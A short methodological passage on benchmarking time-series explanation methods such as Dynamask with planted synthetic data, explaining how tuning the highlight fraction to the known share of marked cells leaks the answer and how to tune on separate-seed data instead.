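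Planted data let developers tune a method using information that a user with real recordings won't have. For example, Dynamask has a setting for the share of cells to highlight, and setting it to the share of marked cells gives the method part of the answer. It is fairer to tune without using the marked cells, such as with a perturbation test on series from a separate seed, and to use them only for the final score.
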